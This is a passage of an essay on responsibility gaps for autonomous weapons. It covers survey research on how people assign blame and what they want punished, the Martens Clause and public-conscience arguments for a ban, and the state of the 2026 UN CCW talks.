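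A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this could work in law. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, since investigators found that the driver had been watching a phone. But the driver, whose job was to watch a machine for hours and intervene within seconds, was the only one to face a criminal charge.

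The military equivalent would be a supervisor with a "stop" button and seven seconds per vehicle. International criminal law gives this supervisor a good deal of protection, because prosecutors would have to prove intent. A negligence charge under national military law is the more realistic danger. Miller's account of meaningful human control would be a useful guide for whoever had to decide on that charge. Under this account, supervisors have meaningful control only if they know how the military is using the weapon and are competent to use it, and if both the technology and the job allow responsible moral judgement.

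Survey evidence shows part of this happening. Arnestad and colleagues found that the mere existence of a manual mode increases blame on the human, and Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold an employee more responsible for a shared mistake when their teammate is an AI. But Zwald and colleagues found that blame on a drone's operator falls as autonomy rises, so the public does not generally blame the human more as the machine takes over. None of these experiments tested the case of an operator who was on shift and could do nothing, so the crumple zone is plausible but unproven there.

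### A guilty machine and unpunished people

Blaming the machine can let people escape responsibility. No prosecutor can charge a drone, so if the public blames the AI, pressure for an investigation may fade. Officials would then have a reason to describe a strike as an algorithm's mistake even when a human had approved it.

Surveys clearly show that people blame machines, but there is much weaker evidence that humans escape blame as a result. In experiments by McManus and colleagues, people blamed a soldier less when a robot was given the job, but in Kneer and Christen's study, they held General Smith more responsible when the pilot sent was an AI. No one has shown that these shifts in blame make the public less interested in a prosecution.

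### A desire to punish with no lawful target

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher describes a problem that could arise even if everyone had the facts right. People who see a serious wrong want someone to suffer for it. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but the robot can't deserve punishment. Its makers and users often won't deserve it either, because they intended no harm and may not have been reckless or negligent. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap. He thinks it could lead to scapegoating, or weaken confidence in the law when courts refuse to convict. He also sees it as an opportunity for those who think legal systems should rely less on retribution.

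A retribution gap differs from Sparrow's responsibility gap. Suppose everyone involved in the strike on the farmer's truck took reasonable care, and the state admits responsibility, pays the family generously and fixes the software. There may be nothing left for the law to do, yet the farmer's relatives and much of the public may still want somebody in prison.

The survey evidence makes this plausible but does not show it. Kneer and Christen found that people assign an AI pilot a fair amount of moral responsibility for a massacre, which is roughly what Danaher's argument predicts. But they did not ask about punishment, and a person can hold a machine responsible without wanting anyone to suffer. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl did study punishment, and found that superiors escaped it more easily by delegating to machines than to humans. Either people wanted less punishment when a machine was involved,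 or they wanted just as much but thought the superior was the wrong target. Only the second would be a retribution gap. To find out which it was, researchers would have to ask how much punishment people want in total and whether the legal outcome satisfies them.

### How public conscience enters the argument for a ban

Public opinion can influence the law of war more directly than through blame for a single strike. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a sentence to settle a dispute about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Later treaties kept this sentence, known as the Martens Clause. The version in Additional Protocol I provides that where no specific rule applies, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

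Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons argue that the Martens Clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. They treat polls showing that most people oppose the weapons as evidence of what the public conscience dictates. They conclude that the weapons are already unlawful, or at least that governments should ban them.

Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do. On a narrow reading, it only reminds governments that customary law still applies where a treaty has no rule. On a broader one, it helps courts interpret unclear rules. Public conscience can make a weapon illegal by itself only on the most ambitious reading. The International Court of Justice did not go that far in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every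 circumstance. The clause has arguably influenced negotiators more than judges. Public conscience featured in the campaign against blinding lasers, for example, which governments banned in 1995.

### Carpenter, Horowitz and what the polls measure

The political scientist Charli Carpenter gave the campaign early evidence with a 2013 survey in which about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. In later polls that Ipsos ran in several countries for Human Rights Watch, about 61% of respondents were opposed. Rosendorf and colleagues report that, among opponents in the 2020 poll, 66% thought that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. Carpenter saw such opposition as relevant to the Martens Clause.

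Michael Horowitz objected in 2016 that such surveys asked people about the weapons without giving them any context. In his two experiments, Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. Answers to the earlier surveys may therefore reflect how researchers framed the question. Horowitz concluded that researchers should be modest about claiming to know what the public thinks of a technology it has never encountered.

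Horowitz's results do not settle what conscience is, however. Many people who say that torture is wrong will waver when a questionnaire adds a ticking-bomb scenario, and we don't usually conclude that they had no moral objection to torture. One could defend Carpenter's reading by treating the answer without context as the moral judgement, and the answer with context as what people would tolerate for the sake of their own soldiers. But a question without context is not neutral either, because respondents have to imagine the weapon. If they imagine one that goes out of control, their opposition is partly a factual belief about accidents.

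It would help to know whether people keep their objection when they learn the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a human. Someone with a moral objection to machines that kill should mostly keep it, but someone worried about accidents should not.

### Whether concern about responsibility changes support

Rosendorf and colleagues ran almost exactly this test in June 2022, and added one about responsibility. They gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed operation in Nigeria against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group. A commander has intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot selects the targets, and an autonomous one, whose program selects them. Everybody read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Each participant then saw one of five versions of the story and said which drone the commander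 should use.

| What the story added | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to misidentify civilians | About 13% |
| The same, and officers will answer for any unlawful killing | About the same |
| The piloted drone is somewhat more likely to misidentify civilians | About 60% |
| The piloted drone is much more likely to misidentify civilians | About 65% |

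The 7% comes from the paper, and the other percentages are approximations calculated from the odds ratios it reports. (An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of preferring the autonomous drone doubled.) The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

Participants' preferences depended heavily on accuracy. Many had apparently assumed that the autonomous drone was less accurate, and a separate survey of 300 Americans confirmed this. Respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Nearly nine in ten people still preferred a pilot even when the risks were equal, but most gave up that preference for a modest reduction in the danger to civilians. For them, having a human pilot was closer to a tie-breaker than to a moral requirement. About a third of participants preferred the pilot even when the pilot was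 much more likely to kill civilians by mistake, and they are the most likely to have a conscientious objection to autonomous drones.

Telling people that officers would be accountable made no detectable difference. It could still have had a moderate effect, because with two groups of about 195 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 13% to about 24% or more. The sentence about accountable officers may also have been too weak to reassure anyone. But participants who explained their choice in their own words rarely mentioned responsibility, which suggests they weren't thinking about it.

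When asked, most people recognise the problem and agree with at least the beginning of Sparrow's argument. In another survey by the same team, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. But those who saw a problem were neither more nor less likely to prefer the autonomous drone than those who did not, so people who chose it did so on other grounds.

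Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, working with Anja Dahlmann, have since extended the experiment to people in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Support was higher in China than elsewhere. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counts against the suspicion that the earlier American experiments had exaggerated support by using terrorists as targets. The new study varied the risk and the enemy but not who would be accountable, so the evidence on accountability still comes from Americans.

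*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger survey that measured moral objections more directly. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries (the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain) how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last use was the least popular in every country. Hostile wording can't explain this result, because the question was fairly favourable to the weapon, describing a defensive system that attacks enemy units and not mentioning civilians.

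Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected to lethal autonomy on principle, for instance whether they believed machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed were more negative about the fully autonomous weapon but generally not about military AI as a whole. Their support for military AI depended more on whether they thought AI benefits society, and then on how hawkish they were. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

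These results partly support the campaigners' case. People in nine quite different countries are uneasy about machines that kill without human involvement, and the unease is specific to those machines. But "least popular" does not mean that a majority rejects them. All three statements in the measure of principle criticise the weapons, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would look more principled than they are. The survey also had no question about whether people worried about who would be held responsible.

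Carpenter and Horowitz therefore both seem to be partly right in their dispute. Jungherr and colleagues cite recent work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey in which some people oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction and others because of the results they expect. The Nigerian scenario suggests the same. A campaign that relies on polls has reason to worry about the second group, who may drop their opposition if a weapon is shown to be more accurate than a human crew.

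The argument from accountability doesn't depend on public opinion. If a court can't punish a commander for a reckless deployment, the law is defective even if few people have noticed, and governments can fix it without consulting the public. The argument is weak as a claim about public conscience, because concern about responsibility has so far not changed people's preferences.

### Where the UN talks stand

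Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

In 2026 the talks briefly looked promising. On 4 September the expert group adopted its final report, which its chair called the product of three years' work, according to a UN transcript. The report set out elements of a possible instrument but left open what kind it would be. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). By then Elmer Schialer,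 a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in 2027.

The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, did not agree to either plan. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

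The expert group has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

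Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", but in its statement after the conference (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC had published a working paper in August on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026). Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Those treaties bind only the countries that joined them, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either.
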